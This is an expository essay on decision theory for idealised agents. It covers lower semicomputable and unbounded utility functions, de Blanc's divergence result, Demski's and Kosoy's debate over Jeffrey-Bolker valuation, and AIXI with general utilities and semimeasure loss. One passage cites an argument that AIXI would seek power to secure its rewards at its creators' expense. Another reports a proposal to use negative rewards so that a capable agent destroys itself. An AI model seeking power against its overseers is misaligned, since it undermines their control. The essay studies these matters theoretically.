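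If a utility function is lower semicomputable, a program can approximate it with estimates that never decrease, so each estimate is a guaranteed minimum based on a finite prefix of the history. Such functions suit goals whose success can be confirmed in finite time, even if failure never can, such as pressing a button, finding a counterexample to a conjecture or receiving a signal from another civilization.

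### Expected utility from below

If a utility function u is lower semicomputable and never negative, and a program can calculate the probability of every prefix, then the expected value of u is also lower semicomputable.

1. Run the program for u on a history h for k steps. In that time it reads at most k symbols. Let u_k(h) be its highest estimate so far, or 0 if it has none above 0.
2. Since u_k depends only on the first k symbols, its expected value is a finite sum over the prefixes x of length k:

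   E[u_k] = sum of P(x) × u_k(x).

3. The estimates never decrease as k grows, so E[u_k] never decreases either.
4. The estimates converge to u on every history. By the monotone convergence theorem, E[u_k] therefore converges to E[u].

A program can calculate each of these sums with a small rounding error, subtract the largest possible error, and report the highest result so far. The reported values therefore approximate expected utility from below.

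The lamp works with probability 2/3, and a working lamp lights each day with probability 1/2. An agent presses the button on the first day the lamp is lit. The estimate after k days is 2/3 × (1 − 2^−k), which is 0.5 after two days and 0.666 after ten. We can work out the limit, 2/3, because we know how the lamp behaves. In other cases no program can compute the limit, for example if the agent presses the button when a randomly chosen program halts.

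The method also helps with planning. There are finitely many ways to act for k steps, so a program can find the highest value of E[u_k] that any of them achieves. As k grows, these values rise to V, the supremum of the attainable expected utilities. For any target below V, the program will eventually find a plan whose expected utility is certain to exceed it. If a first press on day t is worth 1 − 1/t and the target is 0.9, the search can stop with a plan to press on day 11. If the target is V or higher, the search never ends, and the agent can't tell that no plan exceeds the target.

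If utility can be negative, the proof may fail when the prior can be approximated only from below, as is the case for the universal prior. Raising the estimated probability of an outcome with negative utility lowers the estimate of expected utility, so the estimates can fall as well as rise. The universal prior can also assign the continuations of a history less total probability than the history itself, and Wyeth and Hutter's version of the result depends on how the agent treats the missing probability.

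### Who asks for this property

Heinisch (2013) comes closest to defending lower semicomputability as a requirement, in *Save the princess*, a post about giving AIXI a utility function. Heinisch compares assigning utility directly to series of actions and observations with Alex Mennen's proposal, which uses a separate utility function for each environment the agent might be in. Heinisch shows that both methods can represent the same choices, but converting Mennen's version into the direct one means dividing by a probability from the universal prior. As the estimate of that probability rises, the quotient falls, so the result may no longer be approximable from below. Heinisch tentatively prefers Mennen's version because it remains approximable from below; the post's term for this is enumerability.

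The post doesn't explain why an agent is better off with an enumerable utility function. In the comments, Heinisch worries that any approximation to a function that isn't enumerable would miss infinitely large differences between infinitely many futures. Mennen replies that a utility function could take a whole infinite stream as input and still be approximated to any desired precision from a finite part of it. That would avoid the problem, but only for continuous functions, and the button function isn't continuous.

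Other researchers study the property without requiring it. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth hopes to find constraints on reasonable utility functions for agents like AIXI, but doesn't propose this one. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) looked for a perfect agent that is limit computable, a weaker requirement.

### Goals of avoidance

The requirement that utility be approximable from below excludes the goal "never cause harm", which, like never pressing the button, a program can approximate only from above. It allows the opposite goal, "cause harm at least once". This makes the requirement hard to defend as a condition on rational preferences, let alone good ones.

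Negating a utility function turns approximation from below into approximation from above. Wyeth and Hutter similarly note that inverting a set of nonnegative rewards that includes 0 gives an agent whose expected utility is typically not lower semicomputable. Hertling and Janicki (2026), in *Nearly Computable Numbers with Additional Properties*, recall that a number is computable exactly when a program can approximate both it and its negative from below. The same holds for utility functions, so if we require the negative of every acceptable utility function to be acceptable too, only computable functions remain and the button example is excluded.

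Utility that combines achievement and avoidance can be impossible to approximate from either below or above. Suppose utility is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and never causes harm, and 0 otherwise. The estimate has to rise when the agent first presses the button and fall if it later causes harm, so this utility is only limit computable. A bonus for surviving forever also rules out approximation from below. If T years of life are worth 1 − e^−T and an endless life is worth 2, no finite record can guarantee a utility above 1.

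Discounting late harms would make avoidance acceptable, but if a first harm on day n lowers utility by only 2^−n, the agent has little reason to prevent a first harm on day 1,000.

### Comparing two options

To choose between two options, an agent has to know which has the higher expected utility. If it can approximate both only from below, the difference between its estimates may increase or decrease. After a year of computation, its estimates might be 0.42 for option A and 0.40 for option B. B may still overtake A, because the agent has no upper bound on either.

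The estimated difference converges. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, each estimate can rise by at most 1 in total, so their difference moves by at most 2 in total. Hertling and Janicki call the limits of such sequences weakly computable, and these are exactly the differences between two numbers that programs can approximate from below. But the difference may not be approximable from either side. In *A note on the differences of computably enumerable reals*, Barmpalias and Lewis-Pye (2016) prove that for every uncomputable number that a program can approximate from below, there is another such number such that no program can approximate their difference from below or from above.

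The agent can't get around this by settling for a nearly best option. Suppose utility is 1 if a lamp ever lights and 0 otherwise. Option A starts a machine that runs a given program and lights the lamp if the program halts. Option B lights the lamp with probability 1/2. A is worth 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't, while B is worth 1/2 either way. An agent that always picked an option within 0.4 of the best would pick A exactly when the program halts, and would therefore solve the halting problem.

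The agent could make its loss arbitrarily small if its utility function were computable and its environment known, but with a function that is only lower semicomputable, it may have to act while its possible loss is still large.

AIXI illustrates the difference between approximating values and choosing actions by them. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, the universal mixture of environments is lower semicomputable, but the agent that maximises reward over it is not. AIXI's class of environments therefore excludes any that contain another AIXI agent.

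According to Wyeth and Hutter, approximation from below can help to prove that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, converges to the ideal agent. But they note that the known limit computable approximations to AIXI need only limit computable values, so the stronger property of being approximable from below doesn't directly improve them.

### The wrong half of continuity

Lower semicomputability doesn't guarantee a best policy either. The utility of 1 − 1/t for a first press on day t is lower semicomputable, since a program can keep its estimate at 0 until it finds a press and then output the exact value.

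Lower semicomputable functions are lower semicontinuous, but the existence theorem for best policies assumes upper semicontinuity. Applying that theorem to −u shows that every bounded lower semicomputable u has a worst policy, given finitely many actions and percepts. In the example, the worst policy is never to press.

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* proposes the opposite norm, that utility functions should be bounded and upper semicontinuous. This allows "never cause harm" and the bonus for an endless life, but excludes the button function. Accepting both norms leaves only continuous functions, some of which are not computable. One example is the sum over halting programs described earlier, which is continuous and lower semicomputable. Pressing every day is obviously the best policy for this function, but no program can calculate the utility of every history.

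### Payoffs without a ceiling

With finitely many actions and percepts, a computable utility function is bounded, but a lower semicomputable one can be unbounded. An example is the function that assigns each history the day of the first press, or 0 if there is none. The estimate stays at 0 until the first press, on day n, and then jumps to n, which can be any whole number.

An agent that controls the button faces the same problem as the owner of the wine that improves forever. If the payoff depends on the environment instead, the agent may be unable to compare its policies at all.

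Suppose utility is the day on which a lamp first lights, or 0 if it never does, and the agent uses the universal prior. For every m, there is an environment in which the lamp first lights on day 2^m, whatever the agent does. A program for this environment needs a fixed number of bits plus about 2 log₂ m bits to specify m, so the prior gives the environment a weight of at least c/m² for some constant c. The environment therefore adds at least c × 2^m/m² to the expected utility of every policy. This lower bound is about 10c for m = 10 and 2,600c for m = 20, and it grows without limit. Every policy therefore has infinite expected utility, so the agent has no basis for preferring one to another.

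A prior whose weights shrink faster would escape this particular example. De Blanc proved in 2009 that faster shrinking doesn't help in general. His theorem makes two assumptions:

- The prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's code.
- Utility depends only on percepts, and a program can identify prefixes that guarantee arbitrarily high utility.

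Every unbounded lower semicomputable function of percepts satisfies the second assumption, because its estimates are lower bounds on its value. By the theorem, every policy then has infinite or undefined expected utility.

The proof uses a function that grows faster than any function a program can compute. Given a numbering of all programs, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before halting. B is related to the busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

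Suppose some computable function f were at least as large as B from some point on. We could then add a constant to f so that f(n) is at least B(n) for every n. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own number, so some program m prints f(m) + 1. Then B(m) is at least f(m) + 1, which contradicts f(m) being at least B(m). B therefore exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

De Blanc uses these programs to build environments:

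1. For each n, let environment n first reproduce everything the agent has observed so far. It then runs program n until it prints a number N, searches for a continuation with a guaranteed utility of at least N, and shows the agent that continuation.
2. Calculate the lower bounds on the probabilities of the first n environments, and let q(n) be 1 divided by the smallest of them. A program can compute q, so B(n) exceeds q(n) for infinitely many n.
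3. For each such n, one of the first n programs prints B(n). The corresponding environment has a utility of at least B(n) and a probability of at least 1/q(n), so it adds at least 1 to the expected utility.

B grows without limit, so this happens for infinitely many environments, and their contributions add up to infinity. If utility is bounded below, the expected utility is infinite. If a program can also identify prefixes that guarantee arbitrarily low utility, the negative contributions add up to negative infinity, and the expected utility is undefined.

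More observations don't solve the problem as long as utility remains unbounded given what the agent has seen. The environments in the proof produce the observations so far with certainty, so those observations can only make the environments more probable.

The problem also arises without endless time. In de Blanc's earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), the agent gives an unknown function a single number and assigns a utility to the output. He shows that, for a computable utility function, expected utilities converge exactly when the utility function is bounded.

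### Four ways out

De Blanc suggests four ways to avoid the result: valuing something other than percepts, using an uncomputable utility function, considering fewer environments, and bounding utility.

There are other reasons to favor the first. De Blanc compares a utility function over percepts to caring about how one perceives one's family instead of about the family. But changing what the function applies to doesn't by itself make expected utilities finite. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* considers someone who values the total number of happy lives in the universe. For each m, one possible universe contains everything this person has observed so far, followed by f(m) simulations of a long happy life, where f is computable and grows extremely fast. The program for this universe is only about log₂ m bits longer than some fixed length, so its weight falls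 roughly in proportion to 1/m. The number of lives grows much faster, so the expected total is infinite. The argument works for other values too, provided that a program can find universes with provably high utility. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* also assigns utility to universes, but assumes that it is bounded so that expected values converge.

De Blanc's example of an uncomputable utility function is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percepts, the length of the shortest program that generates them. This function is unbounded, but he states that every policy has finite expected utility. Whether this holds depends on the prior. He illustrates his assumptions with a prior that gives the i-th program a weight proportional to 2^−i. Describing program i takes only about 2 log₂ i bits, so the sum of weight times complexity is finite, at least for computable policies.

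With the usual weights of 2^−K, the sum diverges. For each L, there are 2^(L−1) environments that show L binary digits, ending in 1, and then zeros forever. Each has a program of about L + 2 log₂ L bits, so its weight is at least c × 2^−L/L² for some constant c. There are too few short programs to generate them all, so at least half have a complexity of L − 2 or more. For large L, these environments together add at least about c/(4L) to the expected utility, and the sum of 1/L over all L is infinite.

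This way out is not available for a lower semicomputable utility function over percepts, because de Blanc's theorem applies to any such function that is unbounded.

Considering fewer environments can work, but only if the restriction is severe. By the theorem, the agent must exclude some computable environments altogether or give them probabilities with no computable lower bound. Making strange environments improbable at some computable rate isn't enough. If the agent excludes the real environment, no evidence can correct the mistake. Even a single simple environment can cause trouble, as in the St. Petersburg game, where the payoff is lower semicomputable and has infinite expected value.

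A more selective method is to lower the probability of hypotheses in which the agent's choices matter enormously. The work-in-progress notes mention such a "leverage penalty". If a hypothesis in which the agent affects N lives loses a factor of N in probability, its contribution no longer grows with N. One rationale is that few people in a large population can be in a position to affect everyone else, so you are unlikely to be one of them. One objection in the notes is that the other inhabitants might have moral worth without being agents. You could then be the only agent, and your position would not be a coincidence.

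Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, observes that expected utility is always finite if the agent has finitely many possible percepts and looks only a finite number of steps ahead, because it is then an average over finitely many histories. But such an agent gives no weight to a press beyond the horizon, and Heinisch calls the finite horizon a very problematic assumption. For agents with infinitely many possible percepts, Heinisch suggests utilities from the Levi-Civita field, a number system that includes infinite and infinitesimal numbers and that computers can handle approximately. This would let an agent assign infinite utility to a single event. But de Blanc's sum still has no value in this field, because infinitely many of its terms are at least 1 and so the running total doesn't converge, even to an infinite number.

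De Blanc says that bounding utility may be the simplest approach, and it guarantees that expected utilities converge. Another argument for bounding utility doesn't involve programs. Suppose an agent holds a ticket whose prize is certain to have finite utility, but whose expected utility is infinite. Whatever the prize turns out to be, the agent will pay to exchange it for a new ticket of the same kind. Before learning the prize, it would have considered paying to swap tickets a pure loss, because the two were equally good. The agent can foresee this, and might even pay to avoid learning the prize.

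Bounded utility functions cannot represent some preferences. Someone might feel that, for any length of life, a 99% chance of some much longer life and a 1% chance of death now would be better. No bounded utility function can represent this if death now has utility 0 and longer lives are always better, because at some length utility exceeds 99% of its least upper bound.

The day of the first press shows both effects. We can bound it by replacing each day t with 1 − 1/t, which keeps the order of the days and makes every expected utility finite. The original function ranks a 99% chance of a press on day 102 above a certain press on day 100, but the new one ranks the certain press above a 99% chance of a press on any later day. If the agent chooses when to press, this is the earlier example with no best policy.

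## Assigning value to events instead of whole histories

An agent that approximates utility from below still has a utility for every complete history and derives its expected utilities from those. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski proposes that an agent instead assign value directly to events, such as "I press the button this week", and do without a utility for complete histories.

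### Reductive utility

Demski calls the view he rejects reductive utility. It has three tenets:

1. An agent's beliefs are about worlds. A world is, more or less, a complete physical configuration of the universe, described by statements about basic things such as particles.
2. A utility function gives each world a number. Whatever the agent cares about must therefore follow from the physical description. If the agent cares about beauty, for example, the utility function has to contain a beauty detector.
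3. The utility function is computable.

Demski admits that he may be attacking a straw man, since he can't recall anyone defending the whole view in writing. But he thinks people commonly make many of its assumptions. He says computability seems natural because an agent needs to use its utility function, and because it is unclear what it would mean for an agent that is itself a program to have uncomputable preferences. In a later comment, he adds that people expect utility to be computable much as they expect beliefs and physical laws to be.

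Computability is also a stronger requirement than it seems, because it implies continuity and so excludes the button function. Demski points out that a defender of reductive utility might welcome this, because it also excludes the procrastination paradox and the St. Petersburg game. But if it is legitimate to want the button to be pressed at some point, we have a reason to give up reductive utility.

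### Value without complete worlds

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who developed it in the 1960s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Jeffrey's theory applies both belief and desire to propositions, including propositions about the agent's own actions. Every proposition A that the agent considers possible has a probability P(A) and a desirability V(A). If A and B are incompatible, then

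V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose a dry picnic is worth 10, a wet one is worth 2, and a picnic is three times as likely to be dry as wet. A picnic is worth (3 × 10 + 1 × 2) / 4 = 8. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* expresses this averaging with a quantity v that adds up over incompatible propositions, as probability does. The desirability of a proposition is its v divided by its probability.

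Jeffrey does not distinguish utility from expected utility. A dry picnic may or may not have wasps, so its value is an average over those possibilities. The agent can split propositions as finely as a decision requires and then stop. Bolker's theorem assumes that every proposition can be split further, for example by how an additional coin toss lands. A complete world would be a proposition that nobody could split, so the theory doesn't need complete worlds.

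The theorem states that if an agent's preferences among propositions satisfy certain conditions, some P and V represent them. The most distinctive condition is that "A or B" never ranks above both A and B or below both. However, the same preferences can fit very different probabilities. Suppose an agent gives a 1/2 chance to the button ever being pressed, and V(A) is the probability of a press given A. We can multiply each P(A) by V(A) + 1/2 and replace each V(A) with 1.5 × V(A) / (V(A) + 1/2). The new numbers satisfy the averaging rule and rank all propositions as before, but the probability of a press is now 3/4. This is a problem for economists who want to infer beliefs from choices, but it matters less for an agent that already has probabilities and uses them to decide what to do.

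*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* contrasts Jeffrey's theory with the statistician Leonard Savage's. Savage's agents assign no probabilities to their own acts, and they must have preferences about even absurd options, such as one that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's agents can have beliefs about whether they will ever press a button, and they can leave out whatever they consider impossible.

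### The button from day to day

Demski illustrates the proposal with an agent that is unsure when, if ever, it will press the button. Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing it and 2^−(n+1) to first pressing it on day n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Under the button function, the value of any situation is the probability that the agent presses the button at some point.

After k days without a press, the remaining probability of a press is 2^−(k+1), and the probability of never pressing is still 1/2. The value is therefore

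2^−(k+1) / (1/2 + 2^−(k+1)) = 1 / (2^k + 1).

| Days without a press | Initial probability of a later press | Initial probability of never pressing | Value now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/9 |

These values satisfy the averaging rule. At the start, the agent has a 1/4 chance of pressing on day 1, which is worth 1, and a 3/4 chance of waiting, which is worth 1/3. The average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2.

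A program can calculate every value in the table, although no program can compute the button function. The agent only has to update a probability, not find out whether it will eventually press the button. Pressing today is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1/3, so it presses immediately.

Demski presents this only as an example of coherent updating with a discontinuous preference, not as a solution to the procrastination paradox. He also acknowledges that ordinary probability theory allows the same approach. The values in the table are the expected values of the button function, given what has happened so far. The example works because the program only has to compute expected utilities after finite prefixes, not the utility of a complete history, and we could set the same requirement without giving up worlds.

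Now suppose the agent is certain it will press at some point. It gives probability 2^−n to a first press on day n and probability 0 to never pressing. The value stays at 1 however many days pass without a press. Pressing today is also worth 1, so the agent is indifferent, and if it breaks ties by waiting, it never presses.

The agent's beliefs are coherent throughout. Each morning it gives itself a 1/2 chance of pressing that day, and each evening it has not pressed. After 20 days, it has seen an outcome that it initially gave a probability of less than one in a million, but the averaging rule still holds. Jeffrey's theory also leaves propositions with probability 0 out of the preference ranking, so the agent assigns no value to never pressing, even though it never presses. With a utility function over histories, we could at least say that the agent got a utility of 0.

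Lasting doubt about a later press would break the tie, as it does for agents with unreliable successors, but coherence alone doesn't require such doubt.

### Expectations in place of a utility function

Demski's preferred version uses logical induction. Each day, a logical inductor gives every sentence of a formal language a probability, which serves as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The main requirement is that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Demski finds this a clearer standard of coherence than the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms, because the agent may update its expectations in any way that others can't easily exploit.

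Instead of a utility function, the agent has what *Logical Induction* (2016) calls a logically uncertain variable, a formula that defines exactly one number according to a background theory such as Peano arithmetic. An example is "1 if this program ever presses the button, 0 otherwise". For a variable X between 0 and 1, the expected value on day n is the average probability of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", ..., "X > (n − 1)/n". If the four probabilities on day 4 are 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, the expected value is 0.7. For the button variable, all these sentences are equivalent to "the program presses the button at some point", and the inductor learns to give them nearly the same probability.

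These expected values converge over time. The inductor also learns to set its current estimate to what it expects its later estimate to be, so it doesn't delay a revision it can already predict.

A market can settle bets on whether someone ever presses a button. In *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable*, a bet on "ever" pays when the button is pressed, and a bet on "never" pays $1 in advance, which the bettor returns if the button is pressed. Neither method works for a bet that the button is pressed infinitely often, because no finite record can confirm or refute it. Logical induction instead pays out when the background theory proves a sentence. It can also price sentences that the theory neither proves nor disproves, because the market always exchanges a share in a sentence plus a share in its negation for $1.

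### What logical induction does and does not guarantee

Logical induction provides the doubt that breaks the tie in the simple button problem. If the background theory can't refute a sentence, the sentence's probability doesn't converge to 0. To prove this, *Logical Induction* considers a trader with $1 who spends 50 cents on one share of the sentence when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price converged to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for at most $1. Since the theory never refutes the sentence, all of them might still pay out, so the trader's possible profit would be unlimited, which violates the requirement on profits.

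Suppose an agent that uses logical induction never presses the button. If its theory proves only true statements, it can't prove that the agent will press. The agent's probability of never pressing therefore stays above some positive number from some day on, so waiting is worth at most 1 minus that number. Pressing is worth 1, so the agent presses, which contradicts the assumption. Demski therefore regards the simple problem as solved.

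This argument is only a sketch. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so the agent may be wrongly certain for a long time before it presses. A logical inductor remains one even if all its probabilities on day 23 are set to 0. The value of pressing can also be hard to estimate because it is a conditional expectation. If the agent is almost certain that it will wait today, it has to divide one tiny probability by another, and small errors can make the estimate very inaccurate.

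Demski concedes that when there is a real benefit to waiting, an agent that uses logical induction could procrastinate forever, because logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs in the limit about questions such as whether a program halts.

For example, suppose pressing a button is worth 0.5 before a certain program halts and 1 afterward. The program never halts, but the theory can't prove this, so the probability that it halts converges to some positive number. If that number is 0.6, waiting seems to be worth at least 0.6, so the agent waits forever and gets 0. The same happens with a smaller number if pressing early is worth less than that number.

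The agent doesn't even expect the program to halt soon. According to a theorem in *Logical Induction*, the inductor learns to give almost no probability to the program halting within any computable number of steps, such as n or 2^n, where n is the current day. It still gives a substantial probability to the program halting eventually. Demski compares this to believing in nonstandard numbers, which is logically consistent. The chain of theories described earlier likewise proved that an agent would press, but only on a nonstandard day.

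Demski concludes that an agent that examines its own decision-making as well as it can can still be wrong about whether it will stop procrastinating. He adds that people might strongly object if an AI system they built behaved this way, and leaves open what feedback would prevent it.

### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, reviewed the essay and found the case for Jeffrey's framework weak. One of her complaints is that the essay never defines the framework precisely.

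Kosoy agrees with Demski that tying utility to fundamental physics causes a problem. An agent that values configurations of particles would have to redefine its values whenever its physics changed, so it seems better to let it value things like human welfare directly. But Kosoy thinks Jeffrey's framework offers at most a hint of how to do this. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions, explain how observations change their desirability, and include proofs of results strong enough to guide action. Kosoy doesn't think Demski has shown that logical induction can provide all this. Kosoy also doesn't think we need to abandon utility functions, since infra-Bayesian physicalism offers a solution that keeps them.

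Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions. Researchers don't yet fully understand rational agents with computable ones, and Kosoy would rather study this simpler case thoroughly before deciding which generalizations are worthwhile. This is a reason to study computable utility functions first, but it doesn't show that wanting a press at some point is irrational.

Kosoy's strongest point is about the claim that expected utilities can be easy to compute when utility is not. In the example with 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9, we gave the agent the total probability of never pressing, but in other cases no program can calculate that total.

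In Kosoy's example, a fair coin determines the bits of a program one by one. No complete program in the language is the beginning of another, so a particular program of L bits has probability 2^−L. A machine runs the program and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps.

The distribution over histories is computable because a program can calculate the probability of any finite record of days. In n steps, the machine can read at most n bits of the random program, so we can try every string of n bits, see which ones make the machine halt within n steps, and add up their probabilities. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts. This number is called Chaitin's constant, or Ω, and no program can compute it to arbitrary precision.

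To see why, suppose we could compute Ω, and we want to know whether a particular program of N bits halts.

1. Calculate a number q such that Ω lies between q and q + 2^−N.
2. Run all programs in parallel, adding 2^−L to a running total whenever a program of L bits halts. The total converges to Ω, so it eventually exceeds q.
3. If our program hasn't halted by then, it never will, because it would add another 2^−N and push the total above Ω.

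This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Waiting doesn't help the agent compute the value either. Let s_k be the probability that the random program halts within k steps, which we can calculate. After k days without a press, the value is

V_k = (Ω − s_k) / (1 − s_k).

If a program could compute V_k for even one k, we could rearrange this equation to obtain Ω. The value is therefore uncomputable on every day, although it converges to 0.

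Kosoy asks how often utility is uncomputable while all the relevant expected utilities are computable. For the button function and a computable distribution over histories, the value before any observations is computable exactly when the total probability of a press is computable. That probability is computable for a lamp whose behaviour the agent knows. But an agent that takes seriously the possibility that an arbitrary program controls its environment may well face a case like Kosoy's example.

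A logical inductor would still produce an estimate of Ω every day, and its estimates would converge. But if its theory can define Ω and proves only true statements, the limit will be too high. The theory can prove that Ω is larger than any given number below it, because running enough programs is sufficient to show this. It can't prove upper bounds arbitrarily close to Ω, because a program could then compute Ω by searching for proofs, and Ω is uncomputable. So even in the limit, the inductor assigns positive probability to Ω being larger than some numbers that are actually above it, which raises the estimate.

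### Choosing without evaluating utility

A reader of the essay questioned whether an agent needs to evaluate utility at all. People usually compare options by their local effects. A general who wants to win a war can't calculate the probability of victory from everything he knows, but he can tell that some actions make victory more likely. Someone who sees a $100 bill on the ground can decide to pick it up without working out what to spend it on.

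To apply this to Kosoy's example, suppose option A leaves the button to the random program, and option B does the same but also has a separate 1/10 chance of pressing the button on day 1. A is worth Ω, and B is worth Ω + 0.1 × (1 − Ω). No program can compute either value or the difference between them, but B is better because Ω is less than 1.

This works only if the agent can find such an argument. In the earlier example of a machine that lights a lamp if a given program halts, an agent that always chose within 0.4 of the best would solve the halting problem. Demski pointed out that Go programs also rely on quick judgements about which positions are good, but they learn these from feedback, which requires evaluating the result of a game at some point. So someone might still reasonably assume that an agent must be able to compute its utility function.

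Demski later acknowledged that he had combined three separate points and set up a false dichotomy to illustrate them. The first is that an agent can have beliefs about events without having beliefs about complete worlds, and the second is that it can likewise value events without valuing complete worlds. The third is that uncomputable utility functions seem less strange if we start from coherent expectations about events and treat the function over worlds as something that might underlie them. He credited most of these ideas to Jeffrey.

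We can accept some of these points without the others. An agent could value events directly even if some continuous utility function represents all its preferences. It could also have an uncomputable utility function over complete histories and try to estimate that function's expected value. Kosoy's halting example shows that it can be impossible to compute this expected value to arbitrary precision, but the example doesn't count against valuing events.

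## AIXI with a general utility function

Kosoy's example involved one machine running a random program. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, treats every program as a possible environment, so the same difficulty arises in every environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as a mathematical but uncomputable solution to reinforcement learning in arbitrary computable environments.

AIXI normally maximises rewards. Wyeth and Hutter extend it to any continuous utility function over histories. To do this, they must decide what utility an agent should expect when a program in its prior stops producing percepts. This decision can change whether the agent chooses a safe policy or a risky one.

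### From rewards to utility

For an environment ν and a prefix x, let ν(x) be the probability of the percepts in x if the agent takes the actions in x. AIXI's beliefs are a mixture of all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below:

ξ(x) = sum over all environments ν of 2^−K(ν) × ν(x),

where 2^−K(ν) is the universal prior's weight for ν. Observations shift the weights. Suppose two environments start with weights 2^−10 and 2^−12. If the first gave today's percept a probability of 1/4 and the second predicted it with certainty, AIXI now considers them equally probable.

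Let ξ^π(x) be ξ(x) if the policy π takes the actions in x, and 0 otherwise. The value of π is

V(π) = sum over all prefixes x of γ_t × r_t × ξ^π(x),

where t is the length of x, r_t is the reward at step t and γ_t is the discount factor for that step. AIXI follows a policy with the highest value. It has no separate rule for exploration. It tries an unfamiliar action only if the rewards it might discover, weighted by ξ, make up for the rewards it gives up.

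Wyeth and Hutter want a version of AIXI whose goal a user can specify. They refer to an argument that AIXI would seek power to secure its rewards, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward the creators chose. Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* describes an earlier variant by Heinisch that assigns a single utility to the whole sequence of actions and observations.

The formula for V(π) sums rewards one prefix at a time, so it doesn't require the probabilities of complete histories. A general utility function does, and the probabilities that ξ assigns to complete histories may sum to less than 1.

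### Why some weight goes missing

Suppose a program outputs the percept of a dark lamp on each of ten days, then searches for a counterexample to some conjecture before it outputs the next percept. If there is no counterexample, the search never ends and the program never outputs a percept for day 11. In that case, the program assigns probability 1 to ten dark days and probability 0 to every continuation.

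A semimeasure allows such gaps. The continuations of a prefix may have less total weight than the prefix itself, and the difference is the semimeasure loss:

L(x) = ν(x) − (sum of ν(y) over all prefixes y that extend x by one step).

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* emphasises that ν(x) is the probability that the history begins with x, not the probability that x is the whole history. Under one interpretation of the gap, L(x) is the probability that x is the whole history.

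No algorithm can identify all the programs that stop, so we can't simply leave them out. Any universal mixture that a program can approximate from below must lose some weight. To prove this, suppose it loses none, so that the probabilities of all prefixes of a given length add up to 1. A program can raise its lower bounds on these probabilities until they add up to nearly 1, and each bound must then be nearly exact. This would make the mixture computable, but no universal mixture is computable.

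A program can now generate a history by always choosing a percept whose probability is below 0.6. There is always one, because two percepts can't both have a probability above 1/2. After t steps, the mixture gives this history a probability of at most 0.6^t. But the history is computable, so the environment that always produces it has some fixed weight w, and the mixture must give the history a probability of at least w. For large t, 0.6^t is less than w, which is a contradiction. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) uses a similar argument to show that Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable.

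We can still define a mixture that includes only programs that never stop. But Leike and Hutter prove that, for some choices of programming language, no program can approximate this mixture, even in the limit.

Another method is Solomonoff's normalisation, which rescales the probabilities of the next percept so that they add up to 1. If a lit lamp has probability 0.5 and a dark lamp has 0.3, with 0.2 missing, the new probabilities are 0.625 and 0.375. A program can approximate the normalised mixture in the limit, though no longer from below.

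### The missing weight as a chance of death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent that receives no percept can't act again, so its interaction with the environment ends. The paper proves that a reward maximiser behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with reward 0.

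The zero point of the reward scale matters because death ends the agent's rewards. Suppose an agent knows its environment and one of its actions means certain death. If rewards are never negative and some action has positive value, the agent avoids the fatal action. If all rewards are negative, it chooses the fatal action, because death ends the negative rewards. Unlike in standard reinforcement learning, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best, because an agent that dies early collects the constant fewer times.

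Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety mechanism, since they would give an agent a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

AIXI can observe that it has survived but never that it has died. Suppose it starts with equal weights on two environments, one where a certain action is fatal half the time and one where that action is harmless. If AIXI takes the action ten times and survives, it considers the harmless environment 1,024 times as probable as the dangerous one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on its actual path converges to zero, even if the true chance doesn't. It can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

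Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. In an informal account of the work, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth argues against interpreting the loss as death. The universal prior describes a stream of percepts, not the machine that runs the agent. The stream is most likely to stop after prefixes with short descriptions, and many of these have nothing to do with danger. Conversely, AIXI can expect its body to be destroyed and still predict that the stream will continue forever, perhaps with blank percepts or with percepts that its actions no longer affect.

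### The missing weight as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter instead treat a program that stops as making no further predictions. AIXI can use programs to make predictions without assuming that any of them is literally the world. If 20% of the weight is missing after some prefix, the agent has no information about how to divide that 20% among the possible continuations.

It therefore has a whole set of candidate probability distributions and needs a rule for choosing with them. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which comes from the theory of imprecise probability. If utility is never negative, the Choquet value of a utility function u is

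the integral, for b from 0 to infinity, of ν(u ≥ b).

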